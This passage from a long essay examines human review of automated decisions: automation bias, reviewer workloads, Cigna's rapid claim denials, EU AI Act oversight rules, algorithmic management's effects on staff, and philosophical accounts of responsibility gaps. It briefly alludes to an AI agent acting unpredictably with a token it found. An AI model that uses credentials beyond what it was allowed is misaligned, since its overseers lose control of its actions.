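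Human review is a weak check on software when the reviewer struggles with the same cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The doctors ended up agreeing with it in 93 of those 120, so they caught at most 27 of its errors. In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong when working without the AI, so it had seldom misled them.

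*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found that automation bias was fairly uncommon among pathologists, at about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, although the study had too few cases to be sure. However, working under time pressure did seem to pull the pathologists' answers closer to the AI's wrong ones.

Reviewers may find it harder to notice a bias spread over many cases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates to interview, with four minutes for each choice. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90 per cent of the time. Under some conditions, the advice influenced even people who thought it was poor.

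The researchers had matched the competing candidates for quality, so following the advice never meant choosing someone clearly worse. Each participant also saw only two sets of biased recommendations, which gave them little chance to spot the pattern. An auditor who compared hundreds of recommendations would have found it easily.

### Knowing when to overrule the software

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers correct 200 of these but also overturn 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 285 new errors. Review has then raised the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 585. The more accurate the software is, the fewer correct decisions reviewers can overturn before they add more errors than they remove.

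Similarly, in the lung trial, the AI's predictions were right in 97.7 per cent of the assisted readings, but the doctors' final diagnoses were right in only 91.3 per cent. In at least 340 readings, the doctors gave a wrong diagnosis even though the AI had shown them the correct one. The AI still helped them, since 477 readings changed from wrong to right and only 32 became less accurate. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were also reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was correct.

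In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI on their own.

Studies of working professionals have since shown that they don't simply accept what software tells them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges frequently override recommendations, but only some judges do better than the algorithm. A model that received additional information predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the other judges' less accurately. This suggests that the better judges used that information well.

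Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals are less likely to follow an AI's advice when it is discriminatory. They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, but using the fair AI reduced gender bias (EU Policy Lab, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, 2025). In this experiment, improving the software did more good than relying on people to correct it.

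A field experiment found that an algorithmic score can have little effect on professionals' decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10 from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants, but getting the higher score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chances.

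This helps applicants with unluckily low scores, but it doesn't show that the officers chose better than the models, because admissions has no agreed right answer. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters and made the decision themselves, while a bank employee who sees only a fraud score and an "approve" button has much less information.

Lee and colleagues also summarise field studies in which discretion helped and one in which it did harm. Staff who screened child welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used their judgement to reduce a racial gap in accepted cases from 20 to 9 per cent. In a related study, workers were less likely to follow a score when the one displayed was incorrect, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In Kentucky, however, judges replaced the recommended bail terms with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than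 for comparable white defendants.

Reviewers therefore seem most useful when they have relevant information that the software lacks, such as HMRC's payroll records or Uber's interview with a driver in the earlier cases. Extra information doesn't guarantee that review will help, though, because the Kentucky judges also had information that the algorithm lacked.

### Freedom to disagree

Reviewers who are formally allowed to overrule software may still find it hard to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, some local managers discouraged or even forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to change a result.

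Employees may reasonably consider it safer to agree with the system. Someone who releases a payment that turns out to be fraudulent will have to explain why, while someone who leaves a genuine payment blocked can point to the score. An organisation could reduce this imbalance by requiring reasons for both choices. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers justify decisions in their own words, which takes more thought than pressing a button.

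A high rate of agreement between reviewers and a system can be a warning sign, but it is hard to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. If the system was right 95 per cent of the time, good officers might have agreed with it just as often. The figure is more useful if the auditors also know how often officers accepted wrong recommendations.

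Reviewers who are free to disagree may still have priorities other than protecting the person affected. In interviews for the European Commission's study, professionals often put their company's interests before fairness. A fraud analyst whose manager counts only missed frauds has little reason to release a doubtful payment.

Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases for the American health insurer Cigna, said her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). Nurses prepared the files she reviewed, so the errors she found were human ones. In one case, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but the file named the mother as the patient. Day corrected the error, preventing what would certainly have been a denial, but her careful checking slowed her down.

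### Time for each case

Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions a day and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 833 hours a day, which would require about 119 reviewers working seven hours each. If the organisation employs only 20, each reviewer has to handle 500 cases a day and can spend only about 50 seconds per case.

In fifty seconds, a reviewer may be able to confirm that two account numbers match, but can't ring a customer or find out why a courier took a detour. Reviewers therefore have to rely mostly on what the software shows them, without the extra information that makes review worthwhile.

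Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, make a similar argument about staff who approve code written by AI agents. In their example, 10,000 decisions need approval each day, but the 20 reviewers can properly verify only 1,680, or 84 each. They argue that once the number of decisions exceeds the reviewers' capacity by a large enough factor, approval becomes a ritual. Staff still sign off each change, but they rely on signals such as a message that the automated tests have passed.

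They expect this to happen suddenly at some threshold, but they give no data on where it lies. They also argue that more automated checks make the problem worse, because reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. That is plausible when each check only adds a green tick to the screen. But a check can also remove cases from the queue, as HMRC's payroll check did, and leave reviewers more time for the rest.

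### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Cigna's process for rejecting some claims is an extreme example of human review with almost no time for each case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes a patient, Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor had ordered a $350 vitamin D test. Cigna sent a letter, signed by one of its doctors, refusing to pay on the grounds that the test was not "medically necessary". Internal records showed that this doctor had rejected about 60,000 claims in one month.

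Laws and regulations in many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors used the system to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." The reviews took about 100 hours in total and would have taken 25,000 hours at five minutes a claim.

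ProPublica noted that Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The process, PxDx, compares the code for a treatment with the diagnosis codes for which Cigna considers the treatment necessary. Cigna (2023) says that it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the system automatically pays the vast majority of these claims, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. The review happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care. Cigna also says that most patients pay nothing extra and that doctors can appeal a rejected claim or resubmit it with an updated code.

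These points make the harm smaller than the headline figure suggests, but they don't show that the doctors exercised judgement. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports Cigna's statement that a physician reviews each mismatched claim and receives no more than 50 at a time. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a doctor would finish a batch of 50 in one minute. That is far too little time to decide whether each patient needed a test, and if the task is only to confirm that two codes don't match, software can do it without a doctor.

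Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed and dismissed the claims for denied benefits, but allowed the patients to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the patients' insurance claims had broken federal benefits law.

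The case has not reached trial. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed 15 March 2027 in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) as the deadline for finishing written arguments on whether the case can become a class action. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

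### Article 14 and the regulators' conditions

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

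These articles do not generally require a person to examine each decision before it takes effect, and set no minimum time per case. An organisation could therefore train its 20 reviewers well, give them a button that reverses any decision, and still leave them only 50 seconds to review each one.

The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems used in areas such as employment and credit. A law published that July postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley. The law sets a later deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

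Even then, Article 14 will not cover many of the systems in the earlier cases. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts financial fraud detection, so it would probably not cover the software that stopped the £900 payment. The Act also does not count software that only follows rules written by people as AI, which would probably have excluded Michigan's "logic trees". Other laws, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, may still apply.

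The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to evaluate a decision, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that suit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair. The EDPS adds that organisations should give reviewers enough time and train them on examples of the system's failures. The Dutch data protection authority also warned in 2025 draft guidance that a lack of time or an unclear screen can affect the outcome.

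Giving reviewers an explanation of the software's output does not always help. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A bank might do better to show its analyst the customer's payment history than a summary of why the software flagged the customer.

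Having reviewers record their own view before they see the software's result should reduce automation bias. But reviewers must then work through the whole case, and people who have committed to an answer may reject good advice, as the pathologists did. This method probably suits a small number of serious decisions better than thousands of routine ones.

In 2021 the researcher Ben Green argued that people often can't provide the oversight governments expect of them, and that requiring it can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. The newer field studies suggest that professionals are more willing to resist software than his criticism might suggest. But professionals don't reliably resist it in the right cases, so his demand for evidence still seems sensible.

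An organisation can produce some of that evidence by planting errors. Airport security systems insert fake threats into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. A bank could add 50 genuine payments, falsely marked as suspicious, to its reviewers' queue each week. If the reviewers released ten, the bank would know they were catching about a fifth of such mistakes.

### Alternatives to reviewing every case

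Organisations that cannot review every case properly have several other ways to involve people.

| Method | When a person can correct the decision | Who may remain unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before action | Before it takes effect, if the person affected replies | People who miss the notice |
| Appeal that suspends the decision | After the decision, but before it causes most of the harm | People who do not appeal |
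| Random audit | Usually after it has taken effect | Everyone outside the sample, until the organisation fixes the fault |
| Review of selected cases | Before it takes effect | People about whom the software is confidently wrong |

Notice gives the person affected a chance to supply facts that the software lacks. A parent can tell HMRC that they came home by ferry, and a driver can tell Uber that a bridge was closed. Notice works only if the organisation, unlike Michigan, does not treat silence as an admission. Staff could try to reach the people who haven't replied instead of reviewing everyone. Notice is unsuitable where a warning would let a thief move the money.

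An appeal that suspends the decision is a useful second protection. Michigan took Grant Bauserman's tax refund while his protest was still unresolved, although waiting would have cost the state little. Some people would appeal only to gain time, but an organisation can limit this by deciding appeals quickly and charging interest on debts that turn out to be valid. An organisation can't suspend every decision on appeal. If a bank released each blocked payment as soon as someone appealed, thieves could get the money by appealing.

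Random audits are cheap and good at finding faulty rules. With an error rate like Michigan's 85 per cent, ten randomly chosen cases would almost certainly include at least five mistakes. Audits work even for decisions made too quickly for any other kind of review, such as automatic trading limits. But auditors must be willing to question the rule itself, because an auditor who accepted wage averaging would have approved many of Michigan's false findings. The EDPS warns that a sample can miss errors affecting a small group, so organisations may need to include extra cases from such groups.

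Reserving review for serious or uncertain cases uses reviewers' time more efficiently. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily decisions are wrong, and 300 of these errors are among the 1,680 cases the software is least certain about. If 20 reviewers divide these cases between them, spend five minutes on each and catch 60 per cent of the errors, they correct 180. If they instead spend 50 seconds on each of the 10,000 cases and catch 10 per cent of the errors, they correct 50. The catch rates are invented, but reviewers who checked every case would have to catch more than 36 per cent of all errors to correct more than 180.

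Sending cases to a human reviewer when the software reports low confidence works only if the software can detect when it may be wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor points out that many systems cannot reliably detect the limits of their abilities. A fixed rule such as wage averaging produces no measure of confidence. Organisations should therefore also select cases by how much a mistake would hurt the person affected, and review a decision that could cause someone to lose their home even when the software reports high confidence.

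The methods work better together. The 20 reviewers have 140 hours a day between them. They could review 1,300 serious or uncertain cases at five minutes each, audit 100 random cases from the rest at ten minutes each, and hear 45 appeals at 20 minutes each. After 20 working days, the audit would cover 2,000 cases. If it found mistakes in 5 per cent of them, the organisation would know the error rate among unreviewed cases to within about one percentage point. If that rate were similar to the share of wrong decisions in the cases selected for review, the organisation would be selecting the wrong cases.

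## Effects on staff who work under and alongside these systems

When a delivery platform's software suspends a courier, it can change three people's work. The courier loses income, a supervisor no longer judges such cases, and a call handler has to explain a suspension they may have no power to lift. Researchers have studied workers like the courier far more than the other two, mostly by asking them how they feel about their jobs.

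### How common software management is

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's job, such as assigning shifts or rating performance. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers for *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, published in 2025. In the United States, 90 per cent said their firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan.

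These figures count any of 15 kinds of tool, including software that only records working hours. Across all six countries, a much smaller share of firms, 14 per cent, used software to sanction poor performance, while 23 per cent used it to reward good performance.

Workers report less widespread use of these systems. In AIM-WORK, a 2024–2025 survey by the European Commission's research centre in all 27 EU countries, 24 per cent of workers said a device set their shifts automatically, and only 7 per cent said a low rating could automatically cancel a shift.

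### Stress and autonomy

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the AIM-WORK data to compare working conditions and found that workers under algorithmic management generally reported less autonomy, fewer chances to take breaks and more stress. Algorithmic management was most strongly linked to lost autonomy and more intense work where software controlled how people did a task or how fast they did it. Combining several algorithmic management practices tended to make working conditions worse.

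However, the average link between stress and software that directs people's work is very weak, with a raw correlation of only 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match. Such software is also more common in jobs with night shifts, which are stressful anyway. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani found substantial differences between countries, and they point to the role of institutions and organisations in shaping how the software affects workers. If they are right, the same software can be much harder on workers in some workplaces than in others.

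Monitoring is much heavier in online platform work. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) describes a European survey in which three-quarters of these workers reported constant time tracking and half reported screen monitoring.

### Lost income and unanswered complaints

A suspension directly threatens a worker's income. *Driven Out By AI*, by the American campaign group ACRE, surveyed 727 drivers whom ride-hailing companies had deactivated in the previous five years. Futurism reports that 85 per cent had received no warning, almost two-thirds fell behind on bills and 14 per cent faced losing their homes. The survey does not show how often software deactivates drivers or how often it is wrong, and drivers who suffered most may have been more willing to answer.

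Drivers and companies disagree about whether appeals work. In a New York survey of 341 drivers by AALDEF, a legal advocacy group, 95 per cent of the 154 Uber drivers who had appealed were still locked out, according to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*. The Independent Drivers Guild, which helps drivers appeal, replied that it had won back more than 4,000 accounts in a year, or 90 per cent of the cases it opened. Uber could not confirm the 4,000 figure, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*. Both percentages could be accurate if the survey mainly reached drivers who were still locked out, or if the Guild opened only promising cases. A random sample of all deactivated drivers would settle the matter, but only the companies have the list needed to draw one.

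In a Californian survey by the Asian Law Caucus and the campaign group Rideshare Drivers United, one in four drivers who had experienced bias from customers did not file a complaint because they did not know how. Of those who did complain, 3 per cent said that Uber or Lyft had investigated and dealt with the problem adequately, which may discourage other drivers from complaining.

### What workers consider unfair

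*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) reports that Indian gig workers objected partly to rigid rules. A platform may record a trip as late after a five-minute delay, even if the driver was stuck in heavy traffic. The workers also believed that people were controlling them from behind the app, which was true in the sense that someone at the company had chosen the five-minute limit. One worker complained that the company made such decisions without consulting anyone. Another doubted that workers would understand the "maths" even if the company explained it, so publishing a formula might help them less than letting drivers report traffic jams.

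People do not always find software less fair than a human boss. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment comparing AI and human managers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers found no significant difference in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to work for the same manager again. The evidence is useful because the experiment measured performance and compared the two kinds of manager directly. But a person doing a short online task has little to lose from a bad manager, whereas a suspended driver may lose a month's rent.

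### Lost practice and lost discretion

Staff who used to make the decisions gradually lose the skill to make them. An analyst learns to judge suspicious payments by reading many files and finding out which payments were fraudulent. If one case in 200 is a tenancy deposit that looks like fraud, an analyst who reads 40 files a day will see one about once a week. If software takes over and the analyst reads only 40 appeals a month, that falls to about once every five months. Many customers never appeal, so the appeals are also an unusual sample, and the analyst gradually loses a sense of what an ordinary case looks like. When the software fails, the bank has to rely on someone who is out of practice.

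In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) trace the same process through research on several professions. People who delegate their judgement become less able to assess a situation independently or step in when a system fails, and they may lose confidence in what they still know. The paper synthesises other research and contains no new measurements of skill.

One of the few direct measurements comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or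 workload could explain some of the fall.

Comparable figures on skill loss among fraud analysts or benefits officers are hard to find. They could lose more skill than doctors do, because a doctor with an AI assistant still performs every examination, while an analyst whose bank lets software decide alone may have almost no cases to practise on. They could also lose less, because reading a file depends less on quick visual attention than examining a patient does. A bank could measure the loss by testing its analysts on the same set of old, solved cases every six months.

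Organisations also lose skill when they stop training beginners. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, published in December 2026, reports that few firms say AI has played a major role in cutting staff. But the risk of job loss appears larger for people early in their careers, and workers' worries about job security remain substantial. If software handles all the simple cases on which beginners used to learn, a bank may save money for years before it notices that nobody can audit the software. HMRC dropped its payroll check in 2025 because it lacked experienced staff, though that shortage had other causes.

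These systems can shift discretion to other people in the organisation as well as remove it. In the OECD's employer survey, 60 per cent of managers who used the tools said that their decisions had improved, partly because they had more autonomy. European workers report less autonomy under the same kind of software. Both findings can be true, because a manager who sets a target for 200 couriers gains some of the freedom that the couriers' supervisors lose. The survey covered managers who use the tools, so it provides little evidence about supervisors whose decisions the software now makes.

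### Explaining and repairing other people's decisions

Suppose the woman whose £900 deposit the bank stopped gets through to the fraud line. The call handler's screen shows a score of 87 and the word "blocked", but not which data raised the score. Only another team can release the payment. The handler can apologise and pass the case on, but will still be the person the woman shouts at. The Lloyds customer described earlier had a more useful call because the adviser could tell him what looked wrong with the payment.

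One effect of such work is moral distress, a term from nursing ethics for what people feel when they know the right thing to do but their institution prevents them from doing it. Some Robodebt staff told the Royal Commission that they had felt silenced, which fits this definition. Their testimony is good evidence that the problem occurs, but people who come forward to an inquiry are not a random sample. Direct measurements of distress among call handlers and caseworkers in this position are hard to find, so nobody can say with confidence how common it is.

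The OECD's employer survey is indirect evidence of how often these conditions arise. Among managers whose firms used the tools, 28 per cent reported unclear accountability when a decision was wrong, and 27 per cent said they could not easily follow the software's logic. If managers cannot easily follow it, the staff who answer the phones probably cannot either. About a third of managers also said they now needed more social skills, such as active listening, empathy and conflict resolution. Staff who explain a decision may even be blamed for it because they are closest to the failure.

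Repairing a decision can take a lot of work that an organisation's savings figures leave out. Ahmed and colleagues call this work "invisible compensatory labor". *FareShare* (2025) gives a detailed example from Washington State, where the law requires ride-hailing platforms to put deactivated drivers in touch with a state-certified support centre.

1. A representative interviews the driver, often in the driver's own language.
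2. The representative collects screenshots of weekly earnings from the driver's phone.
3. From these, the representative works out by hand what the driver earned on an average day before the deactivation.
4. The centre uses this figure to claim lost wages as part of the appeal.

If the screenshots show earnings of $4,200 over four weeks, or $150 a day, a 30-day deactivation would have cost the driver $4,500. Copying one weekly figure wrongly changes the claim, and *FareShare* identifies this manual work as a source of delay and mistakes. The platform could remove most of the work by sending the earnings record with the deactivation notice. The representatives do not control the driver's account, but state law gives them a formal way to challenge the decision, which a platform's own call handler may lack.

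### What staff gain

Automation can remove work that few people enjoy. In nearly 100 case studies in manufacturing and finance, the OECD found reports of less tedious work, with jobs changing more often than disappearing. In a European Central Bank survey in June 2026, 56 per cent of people who used AI at work said they completed more work, and some said it automated repetitive tasks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. Those who saw no increase in output most often blamed time spent checking and correcting the AI's results. These answers are self-reported and cover AI in general, including chatbots that workers chose to use, so they are weak evidence about software that suspends people.

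Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* cites case studies in which digital management often reduced physical risks but increased psychological ones. For example, a warehouse system that keeps people away from moving vehicles might also time every walk they take between shelves.

Staff who used to make these decisions may benefit from having fewer unpleasant conversations, such as telling a parent that their benefit has stopped. But automation may move claimants' anger from experienced officers to call handlers, who have less power to do anything about it. HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions, for example, brought a surge of calls from claimants.

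Protection from favouritism may be a more important benefit for workers. A supervisor may overlook one courier's late deliveries but take a shift away from a less favoured courier for the same lateness, whereas software applies the same limit to both. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) notes that some workers appreciate this apparent objectivity, although many also feel they have less control and get less feedback. In the OECD's survey, American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers more often saw no effect or an increase. These opinions do not show whether favouritism changed. A company could measure that by comparing how often it sanctioned workers with similar records before and after introducing the software.

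### Consultation, training and the authority to stop a system

The most encouraging evidence concerns consulting staff. FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024) surveyed more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland, in jobs such as warehousing and telemarketing. Those under algorithmic management reported heavier workloads, more stress and more fear of losing their jobs. The harm was much smaller where employees had a lot of influence and managers made decisions openly, and some Norwegian workplaces showed none. The survey relies on union members' own reports, and employers who listen to staff about software probably treat them better in other ways too. Co-author Asbjørn Sonne Nørgaard warns that very intensive surveillance harms the work environment anyway.

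Stress action plans seem to help less than giving workers a say in how the system works. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2021) analysed a 2019 survey of European workplaces and found that those with a stress action plan had lower psychological risks overall. But management technology was associated with about the same increase in those risks whether or not a workplace had a plan. One possible reason is that a stress plan may offer a courier counselling while leaving the five-minute limit unchanged.

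Some evidence also supports training. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* found better outcomes for workers in manufacturing and finance where employers provided training or consulted them. The research dates from 2022, and the employers were again not chosen at random. The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with more than 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers in 13 countries, which should show whether the pattern holds for newer systems and other industries. Almost two-thirds of firms in the OECD's survey on algorithmic management already consult workers or their representatives, so how well firms consult may now matter more than whether they do.

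Evidence on whether staff benefit from the authority to stop a system is much harder to find. In Michigan, MiDAS kept making automatic fraud findings until the agency's director stopped them in response to employees' warnings. If employees could have paused the findings themselves, they might have spared many claimants, though they might also have stopped a system that was working. An employer could test the effects of this authority by letting randomly chosen teams pause one type of automatic block for an hour, provided they told a manager at once. It could then compare false positives, missed frauds, sick leave and resignations between these teams and others.

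## Who is responsible when no person made the decision

A courier whom software has wrongly suspended may ask who is responsible and hear a different answer from everyone involved. Suppose it happens like this:

1. A data supplier updates the map that a delivery platform uses, and puts the entrance of a tower block 400 metres from where it really is.
2. The next day, a courier makes six deliveries to the block. According to the new map, he marked all six as delivered from the wrong place.
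3. The platform scores couriers with a model it bought from a software vendor. In past cases this pattern often meant that the courier had kept the food, so the model gives him 94 out of 100.
4. The platform's risk manager has set the threshold at 90, so the software suspends him. It suspends about 500 couriers a week, and the vendor's tests showed that one in five suspensions at this threshold would be wrong.
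5. The appeals team takes nine days to look at his delivery photographs and restore his account. An executive had told the risk manager to cut refund losses by 20 per cent, and had refused the appeals team two more employees.

At £90 a day, the courier has lost £810. The board had approved the system after reading a report that gave the expected savings but not the number of wrongful suspensions.

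### The responsibility gap

On one view, nobody is morally responsible for the courier's loss. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it.
2. Neither the people who built the software nor those who used it had enough control over this suspension or knew enough about it.
3. Software cannot be morally responsible for anything.
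4. So nobody is morally responsible for the suspension.

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, which disputes the claim about software, points out that some writers on this subject use "responsibility" to mean deserving punishment, while others use it to mean owing an explanation. The argument is much more plausible for punishment than for explanation.

The best-known version of the argument is Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Normally, a manufacturer explains in the instructions what a machine will do, and an operator who then uses it is responsible for the results. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

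A machine that keeps learning while in use does not fit this division. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adapt to the traffic and leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since the sale. People can test how a neural network behaves but cannot read what it has learned, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

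Most of the systems in the earlier cases did not learn. Michigan's fraud findings, Australia's income averaging and Knight Capital's runaway orders came from rules or code that people had written and others could have checked. The delivery platform can also freeze its model after training and test it before each release. Matthias's argument fits AI agents better, since nobody could have listed in advance everything PocketOS's agent might do with the token it found.

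### The problem of many hands

Responsibility could be hard to assign long before machine learning. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this as the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, there may be no one who did or knew enough to deserve the blame for all of it. Most of the officials behind Robodebt could point to colleagues who had also contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems grow more complex and people share more tasks with machines.

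This problem is different from Matthias's. If one woman did every job at the delivery platform, drawing the map, training the model, setting the threshold and hearing the appeals, the problem of many hands would disappear, because she would know everything that anyone there knew. Matthias's problem would remain if the model had kept learning after launch and picked up something she could not have foreseen. The courier's difficulty is many hands, because the model responded to a wrong address as its training would lead one to expect.

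An organisation can reduce the problem of many hands by recording who decided what and making sure that the people who set thresholds hear from the people who handle appeals. If the system learns, the organisation has to limit what the system can do, because better records would not make its behaviour predictable.

### People who chose the risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a commander can have enough control to be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. In his example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander did not choose these victims, but without the order there would have been no risk of the drone bombing anyone. The commander therefore controlled that risk and must answer for taking it. Himmelreich compares the commander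 to someone who operates a machine that kills one of two people at random. Having no control over which of them dies would not excuse the killer.

However, the commander controls only a very vague outcome, since the drone may bomb some targets or none. Such broad control is little help in deciding how much blame is fair. The platform's risk manager knew much more, and chose a policy that would suspend about 100 innocent couriers every week, one in five of the 500 suspended. Matthias considers such statistics useless for assigning responsibility, because an error rate for lifts in general cannot rule out an error by one lift. But managers decide on policies, and an error rate is what they most need to know about a policy.

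Someone who chooses a risk does not always deserve blame. In another of Himmelreich's examples, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but is to blame only if the decision was reckless, negligent or otherwise unjustified. In a thesis on autonomous systems, Porter also traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate, even though they later lacked control and knowledge.

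Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*: either we can trace responsibility to some person, and there is no gap, or we cannot, and it was a mistake to demand that someone take the blame. This is a good reply to the idea that every harm needs a culprit, but it is less help to the courier, who also wants an explanation and £810.

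In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. On this view, people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A careful lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck still owes the parents an account of what happened. Kiener extends this to a self-driving car that crashes for two reasons. Carol's software speeds the car up when it detects a brief gap in the fog, and Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither cause alone would have been enough, but Kiener holds that both Carol and Dan must answer for the crash.

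By that standard, all five parties in the courier's case owe him an answer. But he has probably never heard of the data supplier or the vendor, and he doesn't have time to question all five. Kiener accepts that the real difficulty is dealing with so many answerable people in practice.

### Organisations and named offices

Some philosophers would hold the platform itself responsible. Philip Pettit and Christian List argue that an organisation can face a moral choice, form a judgement about it and control what it does, which are the usual conditions for responsibility. Its decisions can also differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree that the platform should allow automatic suspensions only if the software is accurate enough and fraud is serious enough. One director thinks the software is not accurate enough, another thinks fraud is not serious enough, and the third thinks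 both conditions are met. If the board votes on each condition separately, both pass two to one and the platform allows automatic suspensions, although two of the three directors oppose them.

| | Is the software accurate enough? | Is fraud serious enough? | Allow automatic suspensions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
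| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two questions separately and acts on the results, it will allow automatic suspensions even though two of the three directors oppose them. Blaming individual directors would miss the fault in the board's procedure.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a paper that rejects group responsibility for AI because the people who develop a system have only the machine in common. This is a good reason not to treat the supplier, the vendor and the platform as one culprit, but it has little force against holding the platform responsible, because a company has a board, procedures it can change and money to pay compensation. A stronger worry is that those who made the decision may lose nothing while people who had no part in it pay, as the public did when Michigan settled with claimants.

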